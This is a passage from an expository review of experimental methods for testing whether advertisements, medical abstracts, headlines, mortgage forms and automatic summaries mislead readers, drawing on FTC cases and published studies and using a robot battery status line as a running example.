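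The comparison with a corrected version, which resembles Sobel's comparison with a better available message, may show only that the correction taught people something. For example, adding "101 calories" to a banana poster with no calorie figure would probably make wrong answers less common, and the original poster would then count as misleading. Russo and colleagues discuss a similar complaint, that advertisers would have to educate the public. They reply that regulators often rightly require extra information, such as drug warnings, and that whether to require it depends on how much harm the false belief does. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that the original wording contributed to the error.

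### What makes a correction fair

One way to deal with this weakness is to delete the misleading part without replacing it. Russo and colleagues call this an uninformative correction and regard it as the most conservative test, because deleting the misleading part should reduce a false belief less than stating the truth would. If false belief still falls, the deleted words must have contributed to it.

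Of the five advertisements they describe in detail, only the one for granola bars had a correction of this kind. Deleting "wholesome" lowered misleadingly false answers from 82 to 56 percent. They report the drop as significant at the 0.05 level, but recalculating from their printed percentages and group sizes gives a p-value of about 0.10 on the usual two-sided test and just over 0.05 on a one-sided test. The result for Tang also falls just short of significance on a two-sided test, with a p-value of about 0.054. The drops for Carlton and Diet Imperial are far too large to be due to chance, but both of those corrections supplied the missing fact. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a fuller advertisement would have left people better informed, and weaker evidence that the original wording sustained their errors.

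A fair correction must also leave the honest content intact. An experimenter could eliminate nearly every false belief by removing everything persuasive from an advertisement, but that would make the comparison meaningless. To check, Russo and colleagues asked about one legitimate claim in each advertisement, for instance that Carlton had the least tar. On average, 73 percent of people answered correctly whether they had seen the original or the corrected advertisement, compared with 44 percent of those who had seen neither. Earlier studies had found that the correction the FTC required in advertisements for Listerine mouthwash also weakened people's belief in other claims.

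Joel Cohen and Peter Wright each proposed comparing an advertisement with a bare text of approved facts instead of a closely matched version. Cohen argued that this would hold the advertiser responsible for the entire advertisement, including its pictures. That aim is reasonable when the misleading impression comes from the whole advertisement, but the two texts are so unlike that the comparison would not show what caused a difference in readers' beliefs.

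Sometimes a tester cannot remove a false belief without damaging a true one. Russo and colleagues imagine a new painkiller, Efficax, that relieves every common pain except angina. The more an advertisement convinces people that the drug is powerful, the more of them will assume it works for angina, even if the text says otherwise. The researchers do not apply the corrected comparison in such cases. A regulator would instead have to weigh the two effects, and might accept a 1 percent loss of true belief for a 40 percent reduction in false belief.

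For the battery report, the equivalent check is whether operators who read about the unstable voltage still know that the charge is normal. The corrected line should also fit in the same space as the original, since an added warning may push other information off a small screen.

Even a fair correction can fail to change what people believe. For four of the ten advertisements, the correction did not significantly reduce false belief, which could mean that the original was not misleading or that people ignored the new wording. Russo and colleagues had evidence that the corrections to the two cereal advertisements were ineffective.

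The FTC tested health claims for foods that also contained something unhealthy, such as a food high in both calcium and saturated fat, and found that the wording of the warning mattered. Plain verbal warnings appeared to work better than numbers. One warning that combined the two confused so many people that the FTC had to test it again in a follow-up. A tester who finds no difference between a report and its corrected version should therefore check that readers noticed and understood the correction before concluding that the original isn't misleading.

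### What people think a message said

When someone holds a false belief after reading a message, a tester may want to know whether they think it was in the message. In their study of the weight-loss drug website, Paquin and colleagues asked participants both what they believed and what they thought the website had stated. They randomly assigned the 396 participants to see the accurate headline, the one that left out the diet, or a third with the false advice to "stick to any diet".

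As expected, the false headline strengthened the belief that the drug works with any diet, which averaged 3.61 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.60 after the accurate headline. The headline that only left out the diet had almost no effect on this belief (2.69), but it slightly weakened the true belief that a diet was necessary. A tester who asked only about the false claim would have missed this effect.

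The answers about a second false claim, that the drug was the only thing people needed, showed the opposite pattern. About 28 percent of people who saw either misleading headline thought that the website had made this claim, against 15 percent of those who saw the accurate one. But average belief in the claim hardly differed, at 2.00 with the accurate headline and 2.08 and 2.17 with the misleading ones. With only the question about what the website said, the study would have counted some people as misled even though the website had not convinced them.

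Paquin and colleagues go further and argue that some readers noticed this claim and rejected it. Among people who thought they had seen the claim, those shown a misleading headline believed it about one point less than those shown the accurate headline. This difference could have another explanation. Anyone who thought they had seen the claim on the accurate page had imagined it, perhaps because they already believed it. On the misleading pages, the subgroup would also include people who had simply read the headline the way it was likely to be read. They would lower the average belief even if nobody had rejected the claim. Random assignment makes the three full groups comparable, but not subgroups defined by what people say they read.

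### Copy tests in deception cases

When a company disputes what its advertisement conveys, the FTC may use a copy test, in which people look at the advertisement and answer questions about it. Asking the questions immediately afterwards usually gives more complete results than asking them a day or more later. Most copy tests measure what message people took from the advertisement, and the FTC establishes separately whether that message is true. Russo and colleagues instead measured what people believed about the product itself.

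The case against Stouffer Foods shows how much can depend on the choice of comparison. In 1990 and 1991 the company advertised its Lean Cuisine frozen meals as skimping on calories, fat and sodium, and containing "always less than 1 gram of sodium." According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, the meals averaged 850 milligrams. That is less than a gram, but the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Rules Lean Cuisine Ads Deceptive* (1993) reported that it was more than the government allowed in a "low-sodium" food. A judge ruled against the company in 1993, and the FTC upheld the ruling in 1994.

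Andrews and Maronick, who had both worked for the FTC, reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (1995). Stouffer argued that people would take the advertisements to mean that the sodium was lower than before, which was true, and not that it was low. The FTC's copy test began with open questions, which people answered in their own words. Between 43 and 60 percent described the sodium as low, and only 5 to 14 percent as lower or reduced.

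Stouffer also objected that the FTC had not used a control group to account for people who might already have thought that Lean Cuisine was low in sodium. The FTC accepted that existing beliefs could bias a test but found no sign that they had done so here. Many consumers had believed that the meals were high in sodium, and the FTC record shows that Stouffer commissioned the advertisements partly to change that impression. That belief would have made "low" answers less common. The FTC's argument about the direction of the error is sound, but a control group would have measured its size.

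Stouffer's own copy test had a control, which was the same advertisement with the disputed claims removed. The judge pointed out that this version was still about sensible, healthy eating and was likely to suggest low sodium anyway. He called it "a control that assured the outcome", because if the control also misleads people, the difference between the groups will be small however misleading the original is. A test of a status line against a corrected version would have the same flaw if the corrected version kept the misleading implication.

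Andrews and Maronick describe two other kinds of control. One is a different advertisement for the same brand, which keeps the brand's reputation in the comparison but may also carry over the impression that an earlier campaign created. The other is no advertisement at all, which works badly if nearly everyone has seen the campaign. Kraft's disputed advertisements for cheese slices had reached 95 percent of Americans an average of nine times in 1985, so people in a no-advertisement group would also have been influenced by them. The researchers in that case used a different Kraft advertisement as the control. Between 0 and 30 percent of people took the disputed messages from it, compared with 47 to 74 percent for the disputed advertisements.

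The same problem would arise with an operator who has read "battery charge is normal" every day for a year. If a tester blanked her screen for one shift, the earlier reports would still influence what she believes. The tester would need new operators for a real no-report condition, or would have to use the corrected line as the comparison instead.

A no-report group can also fail because people will not guess. In the FTC study of food claims, some advertisements didn't mention sodium or saturated fat, and only a third to a half of the people who saw them were willing to choose an answer about those nutrients. This weakened the test of whether a health claim had made people think better of the food than it deserved. People who answer may be more confident or better informed than those who don't, so a tester should report how many refused alongside the average.

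### Misunderstanding that would happen anyway

People also misunderstand messages that nobody would call misleading. In the early 1980s the consumer researchers Jacob Jacoby and Wayne Hoyer compared how well people understood the same material on television, as sound alone and in print. People understood print best, for both advertisements and news. The gap for news shows that errors can depend on how people receive a message even when nobody is selling anything. According to Paquin and colleagues, it is common in memory research for 30 percent or more of people to recognise statements they never saw.

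Direct questions add to the problem, because some people say yes to whatever the questioner suggests. A copy test can measure this with a control question about something that the advertisement did not claim but that could plausibly be true of the product. In the Stouffer case, the FTC's researchers asked the same question about sugar as about sodium, so they could subtract the percentage who said yes about sugar from the percentage who said yes about sodium. Andrews and Maronick note that the control must not be too close to the disputed claim. Cholesterol would be a poor control for fat, for example, because people associate the two.

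A control question mainly corrects for careless or agreeable answers, while a control group corrects for beliefs that people already held and impressions they formed from the rest of the advertisement. The percentage left after subtracting the control's percentage is often called the net deception rate. In an invented example, 40 percent of operators who read "battery charge is normal" say that the screen reported the whole battery to be sound, and 12 percent say that it reported the motors to be sound, though it never mentioned them. The net rate is then 28 percent.

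Subtracting the control group's result can understate an advertisement's effect, because some people in that group may have got the false idea from seeing the same advertisement earlier. In the Kraft case, the judge therefore described the difference between the groups as the minimum number of people who would take the claim from the advertisement.

Asking about a belief can also change it. Russo and colleagues give the example of a lottery advertisement that dwells on how to spend a million dollars. Most people would think and say their chances of winning were small if asked, though they might have bought a ticket without considering the odds. The question would make the advertisement appear less misleading than it was. Similarly, an operator asked how likely her battery is to fail may begin to wonder about it for the first time that day.

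Courts have been stricter about controls in some lawsuits between companies. Johnson & Johnson's joint venture with Merck accused the maker of Tums, an antacid, of exploiting an unproven belief that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease. The court gave the survey evidence little weight, partly because it had no control group to account for what people already believed. In a case over the painkiller Aleve, the makers of Advil presented a survey in which 30 to 35 percent of people took the advertisements to mean that Aleve was better or lasted longer. The court criticised the survey for not controlling for what people already thought about the two drugs, and refused to block the advertisements. Andrews and Maronick contrast these decisions with the FTC's position in Stouffer that its precedents did not require a control advertisement for open questions.

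The stricter approach makes sense when a message is accused of exploiting a false belief, because that belief is then expected to be common with or without the message. But a no-advertisement group would not settle such a case, as the Carlton experiment shows. Both groups would show the same false belief, and the accuser would still need a corrected version to show that different wording would have helped.

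### How many misled readers are enough

Some researchers wanted to count an advertisement as misleading once it had misled a fixed percentage of people. Russo and colleagues call choosing that percentage the "n percent" problem and consider it insoluble, because researchers would have to use one number to judge both whether an advertisement misleads and how much that matters. The granola advertisement would count as misleading under almost any cutoff, even though it had not made the false belief more common. An advertisement that misled only a few doctors about a drug might fall below the cutoff and still do great harm.

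Russo and colleagues propose to settle the first matter with a statistical test of the difference between groups, and to leave the second, the judgement about harm, to the regulator. This separation is useful but incomplete, because the result of the test depends on how many people take part. With thousands of participants, a difference of one or two points could be statistically significant, while the 28-point difference for Kellogg's was not. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number of participants also requires a judgement about harm, because a more harmful error justifies a larger study. A tester should therefore report the size of the difference and its margin of error, as well as whether it was significant.

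The percentage should also describe the intended audience, because the FTC looks at how that audience would take a message. Stouffer complained that the FTC had surveyed only women aged 25 to 54 who did the household shopping and had recently bought a frozen meal. The judge replied that Stouffer had aimed the advertisements at these women, and that nothing suggested other people would have answered differently. Similarly, a status line that misleads 5 percent of all employees may mislead most of the new night-shift operators.

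The percentage of people misled does not show how wrong they were. In the Carlton test, someone who thought the second-lowest brand had 2 mg of tar counted the same as someone who thought it had 10 mg, though the first was wrong by 1 mg and the second by 9 mg. Russo and colleagues chose percentages because they are easy to understand and allow comparisons between products, but they recognised that measuring the size of each error would give more information from the same number of people.

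## Experiments on abstracts, headlines and disclosure forms written by people

Russo and colleagues had to establish the facts about each product before they could count an answer as wrong. This is easier when a short text summarizes a document or a set of figures that the tester already has, as a medical abstract summarizes the results of a trial, a headline an article, and a mortgage form the terms of a loan. The tester can decide in advance which belief the source supports, or which choice is best, and then count how many readers reach it.

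In some of these experiments readers give a rating, while in others they answer factual questions or make a choice. People can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another after reading the same text, so how misleading a text appears depends partly on the task.

### Ratings of a treatment's benefit

In medical research, "spin" means reporting that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results show, whatever the writer's motive. A trial usually names a primary outcome in advance, such as how long patients survive. If the treatment does not significantly improve that outcome, the trial has not shown that it works. An abstract can hide this without saying anything false, for instance by reporting only the secondary outcomes that improved. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of the 71 trials it examined,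 most often optimistic words such as "encouraging" for a result that was not significant.

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested whether spin in abstracts influences experts. They recruited 300 clinicians who had published or run trials, or had reviewed grant applications. They randomly assigned each clinician to read an abstract with or without spin, about a cancer trial whose primary outcome was not significant. The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

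Both versions of an abstract described the same trial, so both groups of clinicians should have given the treatment the same rating. The difference between their ratings therefore shows that the wording changed their judgement. The experiment cannot measure how far either group was from the truth, because a non-significant result does not prove that a treatment is useless and so does not establish the correct rating.

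The clinicians who read the version with spin also rated the trial as less rigorous (an average of 4.5 against 5.1), so some of them probably noticed that something was missing. We can't tell from averages whether the same people were both suspicious of the trial and hopeful about the treatment. The two groups did not differ significantly in how important they thought the study was or in whether they wanted another trial.

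Boutron and her colleagues later ran three similar experiments on patients, using news stories instead of abstracts. Earlier evidence had suggested that spin passes from abstracts to news stories. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) followed 41 trials and found spin in 17 of the abstracts. For 16 of those 17, the press release and the news contained the same spin. Of the 24 trials whose abstracts had no spin, only three had spin in the press release.

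In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) selected 30 news stories with spin, ten for each of three kinds of study, and wrote a version of each without spin. Each experiment had 300 participants from an online community for patients and their carers, and each participant read one story. The table gives the average ratings of the treatment's likely benefit. The interval for the clinicians comes from *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review from 2017.

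| Readers and texts | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, abstracts of cancer trials | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Patients, news of animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Patients, news of early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Patients, news of later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

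The effect on patients was between 0.7 and 0.9 standard deviations of people's ratings, while the interval for the clinicians implies an effect of roughly 0.25. Boutron and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller for clinicians because they have more experience interpreting research, and because abstracts contain less spin than news stories and more information about the trial.

The way the researchers chose and rewrote the stories may also explain part of the difference. They started with the studies that had attracted the most attention and, when several stories about a study contained spin, chose the one with the most. The results therefore apply to heavily spun news and probably overstate the effect of an average story. The researchers also added cautions to the stories, as well as deleting misleading passages. For animal and laboratory studies, the standard caution was that fewer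 than 1 percent of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. Readers may have given lower ratings because of this new fact rather than the absence of spin, as with the informative corrections in the advertising experiment. A third version with the spin deleted and nothing added would have separated the two effects.

The patients who read the stories without spin were not necessarily well informed either. They rated treatments from animal and laboratory studies 5.8 out of 10 on average, although the added cautions made clear how rarely such treatments reach patients. The 5.8 does not mean 58 percent, because the scale did not ask for a percentage and a drug might help patients without winning approval. But treatments that had already reached late-stage randomised trials received only 4.9. The comparison is rough because the stories concerned different treatments, but it suggests that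 the ratings did not closely follow the strength of the evidence. A rating scale like this can detect whether one version of a text makes readers more optimistic than another, but it is a poor way to measure how far their beliefs are from the truth.

Unlike the experiments above, the design used by Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation* can separate the effect of spin from the effect of the result itself, so the two can be compared. They wrote four versions of an abstract for an invented trial, one for each combination of spin or no spin and a significant or non-significant result. They gave each participant, a health student or professional, one version to read.

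### What reading the article repairs

The patients and clinicians in the spin trials had only the short text, but people who see a misleading headline often have an accurate article directly below it. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested how far people correct the headline's misleading impression as they read the article.

In the first experiment, the misleading headlines emphasised a secondary point in an article instead of its main one. Readers of factual articles were better at remembering details that fitted the headline than details that did not. For instance, they recalled a declining burglary rate mentioned in the headline more easily than the opposite trend, which appeared only in the text. But they still drew sound conclusions from the article. According to a New Yorker account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines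 sometimes matter* (2014), the mismatch was obvious enough for readers to notice it and adjust.

The second experiment used articles about a crime, each with a photograph of either the criminal or the victim. Sometimes the headline was about one of them while the photograph showed the other. According to 5election's *HOW HEADLINES CHANGE THE WAY WE THINK ?* (2015), readers rated a victim's face more negatively if the headline had been about the criminal, and a criminal's face more positively if it had been about the victim, even though the caption and text made clear who was in the picture.

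So reading the source corrected people's conclusions about the factual articles, but it did not fully correct their memory of the details or their impressions of the faces. One explanation, which *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* adopts, is that a headline acts as an "advance organizer", which people use to sort and interpret what they read next. 5election concludes that subtle misinformation does more damage than blatant misinformation because readers correct only what they notice. This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in their articles and questions as well as in how subtle the misdirection was.

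These results suggest that a full-source group should receive the record alone, without the short report. Suppose a tester shows one group of operators the line "battery charge is normal" and another group the same line followed by the complete record. Even if both groups are equally calm about the battery, the line may have done harm, because it may have influenced how the second group read the record. A separate group could receive the line and the record together, in addition to the group that receives only the record, to show how much the record corrects any false impression the line gives.

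Ecker and colleagues' findings also show why a single question isn't enough. The headlines on the factual articles made readers' memory worse but didn't distort their conclusions, so a test of conclusions alone would have missed the problem. How much this matters depends on what readers will do with the article. Someone who only needs the main point has lost little, but someone who has to repeat the figures a week later may repeat only the half that the headline mentioned.

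### Choosing the better drug or the cheaper loan

Asking readers to make a choice can show whether a misreading would leave them worse off, but the choice has a correct answer only if one option is better for everyone. According to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, people who took the sleeping pill Lunesta fell asleep 15 minutes sooner and slept 37 minutes longer than people who took a sugar pill. Reasonable people may disagree about whether this is worth the side effects, so a tester could ask what readers believe about the drug but could not mark their decision to take it as right or wrong.

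Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, researchers at Dartmouth's medical school, avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2009. It tested their "drug facts box", a table that lists a drug's benefits and side effects with figures from clinical trials. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* reports that 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs of different types, one of which was clearly better. According to Dartmouth Medicine, the advertisements used real data but invented drug names, so people could not rely on their existing opinions of a brand. One group saw the advertisements with facts boxes, and the other saw them with the "brief summary" that normally accompanies drug advertisements.

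With the facts boxes, 68 percent of people chose what the researchers called the "objectively better drug". The researchers described this result as a dramatic improvement, but about a third of the people who had the relevant figures still did not choose that drug. Choosing between the two drugs at random would give the right answer half the time.

A second trial tested drug facts boxes for two drugs that people take to prevent heart disease, a cholesterol-lowering statin and the blood thinner Plavix. The researchers recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers. The registry entry in MedPath's *The Drug Facts Box* gives a target of 260 participants and lists outcomes such as knowledge of each drug's benefits and side effects. HealthDay reports that the boxes may improve knowledge and judgement.

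The ordinary advertisements contained no figures on how well the drugs worked, so these trials compared people who had the most important facts with people who did not. The trials are good evidence that the public can use such figures, but weaker evidence that the advertisements misled anyone, because people who chose the worse drug may have been guessing.

Mortgages have a similar advantage for testers, because one loan can be cheaper than another and otherwise identical. Lacko and Pappalardo (2007), in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, used this in an experiment for the Federal Trade Commission. In late 2005, interviewers showed 819 recent borrowers in 12 places across the United States disclosure forms for two imaginary loans. About half saw the forms then in use, a Truth-in-Lending statement and an estimate of the fees due when the sale is completed. The rest saw a three-page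 form that the researchers had designed.

Both loans were for $176,000 at 5.87 percent over 30 years. One had $8,052 in fees and the other had $7,026, so the second was $1,026 cheaper and nobody had a good reason to prefer the first. The borrowers said which loan would cost them less, and then which they would choose. They could look at the forms the whole time, so forgetting could not explain a wrong answer.

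With the current forms, 63 percent of the group correctly identified the cheaper loan but 76 percent chose it, so at least 13 percent chose it without having identified it as cheaper. Many of these people had probably said that the two loans cost the same, as 24 percent of the group did. Someone who believes this can still pick the cheaper loan by luck or after a second look at the figures.

The new form raised the share who identified the cheaper loan by 13 points, to 76 percent, but raised the share who chose it by only 8 points, to 84 percent. It halved the share who thought the loans cost the same, from 24 to 12 percent. The share who mistook the more expensive loan for the cheaper one hardly changed, at 11 percent with the current forms and 12 percent with the new one. Data on choices alone would not have shown that the form reduced one kind of error but not the other.

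The loans differ in cost by a known amount, which sets an upper limit on the average decision regret. If everyone who did not choose the cheaper loan had taken the other one, the average regret would have been about $246 with the current forms and $164 with the new form. The real figures would be lower, since some of these people said they didn't know or would take either loan.

### Correct figures that borrowers misread

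After these two questions, the interviewers gave borrowers the papers for another pair of loans and asked about individual costs. About half the borrowers saw a fairly simple pair, and the others a more complicated pair that included optional insurance and a very large final payment (a balloon payment). Lacko and Pappalardo found that borrowers answered 61 percent of all the questions correctly with the current forms and 80 percent with the new form.

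| Task | Correct with current forms (%) | Correct with new form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Say which loan costs less | 63 | 76 |
| Choose the cheaper loan | 76 | 84 |
| State the size of the loan | 49 | 87 |
| Identify charges for optional insurance | 26 | 70 |
| Identify the balloon payment | 70 | 70 |

The question about the size of the loan is the most similar to the battery line, because most of the errors came from a correct number. The Truth-in-Lending statement gives an "amount financed", which by law is the loan minus certain fees. Suppose someone wants to borrow $200,000 and the lender adds $15,000 in fees to the debt. She owes $215,000, but the statement gives the amount financed as $200,000, the sum she asked for. She could easily conclude that she is paying no fees.

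When interviewers asked how large the loan was, 36 percent of borrowers with the simple loans and 43 percent of those with the complicated ones wrongly gave the amount financed. The correct figure was at the top of the other form, although the law did not require it there. Including the right number was therefore not enough to prevent the mistake while a different number had a more misleading label. The new form dropped the amount financed and gave the full loan amount with a breakdown, so it changed more than a single line. The comparison shows that a better form was possible, but not how much each change contributed.

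With the current forms, borrowers gave wrong answers to about 30 percent of the questions and said "don't know" to only about 4 percent. This suggests that the forms more often left people mistaken than aware that they didn't know, though some may have guessed because an interviewer was waiting for an answer.

Two of the questions show how a test can hide errors. One asked whether a loan included charges for optional products. With the current forms, 57 percent of borrowers answered correctly when the loan included such charges, and 47 percent did when it did not. People guessing at random could have produced similar results. When interviewers asked those who had said yes to name the products, most answered incorrectly, and the share who had actually found the insurance fell from 57 to 26 percent.

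The other question asked for the total fees, which some borrowers confused with the cash due when the sale was completed. The two amounts differed for the simple loan, and 77 percent of people with the current forms answered correctly. For the complicated loan both amounts happened to be $5,303.39, and 92 percent answered correctly. Lacko and Pappalardo concluded that people had not understood the complicated loan better. Those who confused the two terms still gave the right number, because it appeared on both lines. A tester should therefore choose examples in which the likely misreading gives a different answer from the correct reading. For the battery line, that means including batteries with normal charge but unstable voltage, since an operator who takes "charge" to mean "condition" will be right about every sound battery.

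Adding a fact can also make a form worse. In an earlier FTC study, 90 percent of people identified the cheaper of two loans from a simple form with nine to twelve figures. When researchers added true information about the yield spread premium, a payment from a lender to a mortgage broker, the proportion fell to between 63 and 72 percent, even though the difference in cost between the loans was the same.

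People's ratings of how easy a form was to understand were a poor guide to whether they had understood it. Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 36 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant extremely easy to understand, the borrowers gave the Truth-in-Lending statement an average of 8.3 and the fee estimate 7.0. But many mistook the amount financed for the size of the loan. About a third thought that a "discount fee", which a borrower pays to get a lower interest rate, was a discount they had received, including one who was pleased with a $4,700 "discount".

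The current forms were fairly clear by these ratings and adequate for three-quarters of borrowers when choosing a loan, but they failed half of borrowers on the question about the size of the loan. The results differ because each task tests something different. A lender defending the forms could have quoted only the ratings, and a critic only the answers about loan size. A tester should therefore decide which misunderstandings would be harmful before seeing any answers, and should report the results for all the tasks.

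### Readers who can look further

In the health news trials, the researchers removed the names of the drugs, journalists and news outlets, along with any reference to the original study, so participants could not look up the research or consider whether they trusted the outlet. Outside an experiment, readers can often find out more. Boutron and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys that found people follow up health news about two-thirds of the time, for instance by searching for more information or talking to someone. Some of the false optimism that the trials measured might therefore not last.

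The clinicians in the 2014 trial were more interested in reading the full article if the abstract contained spin (5.1 out of 10, against 4.3). This interest could partly correct the effect of spin if it led experts to read the article. But they may not read it, and the headline experiments suggest that reading would not remove every effect of the first impression.

Seeking more information doesn't always help readers. Many of the borrowers whom Lacko and Pappalardo interviewed had asked the lender or broker, who had an interest in the sale, to explain the forms. A borrower who understands only what the lender or broker chooses to explain may never hear about the worst terms. One woman learned what her $2,600 "discount" meant only when she asked about it at the loan closing.

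An experiment can also make readers more careful than usual. Participants in the mortgage test spent about 30 minutes with the papers and answered questions about them one by one, whereas many of the people interviewed had clearly not read their own forms closely. Lacko and Pappalardo note that the test could not easily assess whether people would bother to read a form at home. The new form's benefit in practice could be larger than in the test if it is less intimidating, or close to zero if people ignore both forms.

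There is little evidence on what readers do after reading a misleading report. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* found only two reports among 35 that examined how spin affects readers' interpretation, and only one of those concerned actual decisions. That report compared published articles on antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration's judgements of the same trials. The comparison shows a disagreement over the evidence, but not that the wording led any doctor to prescribe differently. Boutron and colleagues describe a more direct case, in which patients with the fatal nerve disease ALS began taking lithium after a study in animals and a few people. Later research found that lithium had no effect. However, the case had no comparison group who had read a more cautious account, and people with a fatal illness might have tried the drug anyway.

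A tester could imitate ordinary reading more closely by giving people the short text with a link to the full source and recording who opens it. The main comparison should still include everyone in each group, whether or not they opened the source, because people who choose to open it are likely to be more careful or more worried than the rest.

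## Experiments on automatic summaries

In the FTC's mortgage experiment, one loan was the right choice because it cost less. Most decisions that people base on a summary have no such right answer. A librarian who orders a book after reading a summary of a review has not made a mistake just because another librarian would have passed it over. For such cases, Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, proposed that a summary serves its purpose if people make the same decisions from it as they make from the source.

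### Matching the decisions people make from the source

Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, imagined a service that sends public libraries summaries of reviews from literary weeklies. Checking that each summary names the book and the reviewer is easy, but it shows little about whether the summary is useful. A tester learns more by recording whether librarians can reach a decision at all, although if they can't, the problem may be in the original review. The best evidence is whether they reach the same decision from the summary as they would from the review.

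She thought the two usual tests were much less useful than people supposed. One test checks whether a summary has kept the important ideas of its source, but nobody had a reliable way to list those ideas and match them between two texts. The other compares an automatic summary with one written by a person, which assumes that the person's summary is the best. Research on indexing had already cast doubt on this assumption, because automatic index entries of quite different kinds could be as good for finding documents as the entries people wrote.

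Both tests also leave out what the summary is for. Sparck Jones argued that no summary is good for every purpose, since its value depends on who reads it, in what situation and for what use. A line about the robot's charge may be all that someone deciding when to plug it in needs, but it may mislead someone deciding whether to send it out.

Her standard is hard to apply. A librarian who has read the review can't then judge the summary as if she had not, so the tester needs separate groups. The tester must also compare the groups' orders book by book, because each group could order 50 of 100 books without any overlap. Sparck Jones expected that such a study might have to be quite large, because price and other factors also influence what libraries buy.

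The standard also doesn't assess the source itself. If a review is unfair to a book, a summary that repeats the unfairness will pass. People who read the full source can still decide badly, like the operators who missed the voltage dips in the full record.

In 1998 the US government's SUMMAC evaluation tested 16 summarising systems in a similar way. In one of its main tasks, professional analysts read either a full document or an automatic summary of it, and decided whether the document was relevant to a given topic. The organisers scored these decisions against existing judgements of relevance. Summaries as short as 17 percent of the full text made the analysts almost twice as fast, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

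This is good evidence that a short extract can show what a document is about. It is much weaker evidence about false beliefs, because readers can judge relevance correctly despite errors that would ruin other decisions. An analyst collecting documents on battery faults should accept both a report that finds a fault and one that rules a fault out. If a summary reversed the finding, her choice would still be scored as correct.

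### Choosing sentences that lead to the same prediction

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, wrote a program that builds a summary from the sentences most likely to lead to the same decision as the full text. They point out that a doctor assessing someone's risk of pancreatic cancer has no use for a summary that mentions a knee injury, even if the injury takes up a good part of the medical notes.

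Hsu and Tan used the review site Yelp as their test case. They trained a language model on 64 percent of 18,112 restaurants to read the text of a restaurant's first ten reviews and predict its average rating after 50. The trained model, which they call f, can predict a rating from any piece of text, including a single sentence.

The program then looks for the set of sentences S, taken from the ten reviews X, that gives the lowest value of

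L = α log |f(S) − f(X)| + β log W(S, X) + γ R(S)

The first term is small when the model predicts nearly the same rating from the summary as from all ten reviews. Because of the logarithm, reducing the gap from 0.1 stars to 0.01 lowers the term as much as reducing it from 1 star to 0.1, so the program still favours a closer match when the gap is already small.

That term alone could produce a poor summary. Suppose half the sentences about a restaurant each suggest five stars, the other half each suggest one star, and the model predicts three stars overall. Two bland sentences that each suggest three stars would match this prediction but hide the disagreement. The term W prevents this. The program runs the model on each sentence separately, and W (the Wasserstein distance) measures how far the predictions for the summary's sentences would have to move, on average, to match the distribution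 of predictions for all the sentences. For the two bland sentences, W is two stars.

The last term, R, penalises repetition. It adds up how similar each sentence in the summary is to the other sentence most like it. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of the three terms, and all equal one in the main version.

Trying every possible set of sentences would take too long, so the program builds the summary one sentence at a time. It chooses the first sentence by W alone, because otherwise it might start with the sentence closest to the overall prediction. It then adds whichever sentence lowers L most, and keeps the four best partial summaries in case an early choice turns out badly. The ten reviews average 1,621 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the finished summary has a little over 50.

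The model made almost the same predictions from the program's summaries as from the full reviews. The mean squared difference was 0.0005, a typical gap of about 0.02 stars. For a standard summariser trained on news articles it was 0.339, or about 0.6 stars, hardly better than for randomly chosen sentences (0.356). But the program chose its sentences to suit this particular model, so the result mainly shows that it achieved its objective. People might read the same sentences quite differently, especially as the summaries were less grammatical and coherent than those of the other methods.

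Hsu and Tan therefore tested the summaries on people. They showed participants summaries for two restaurants in the same city and asked which would have the higher rating after 50 reviews. They had considered asking for a predicted rating, but decided that people could not be expected to tell a 4.1 from a 4.2. The two restaurants had the same average rating over their first ten reviews, so participants could not use it to guess, but their later ratings differed by at least one star. Hsu and Tan used 200 of the 1,028 pairs that met these conditions and collected three guesses per pair for each of four kinds of summary.

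Only the readers of the decision-focused summaries did better than chance. The readers of random sentences, of the news summariser's extracts, and of the sentences that had most influenced the model's prediction did not. These null results are a useful warning, because one of the failed methods was an established summariser. However, with 600 guesses for each kind of summary, only about 54 percent would need to be correct to beat chance.

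Unlike the test with librarians, this test has a right answer that depends on neither the summary nor the source, because it uses the later ratings. But no group read the full source. Hsu and Tan had planned to show some people all ten reviews, but dropped the idea when participants in a pilot study found the material overwhelming. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn something from the summaries, but not whether they would have made the same decisions from the reviews.

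### Buying a product after reading a summary

The participants in that test saw only sentences copied from reviews. A current language model writes its own sentences, so it can change the tone of a text as well as its content. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) tested whether such changes affect what people say they would buy.

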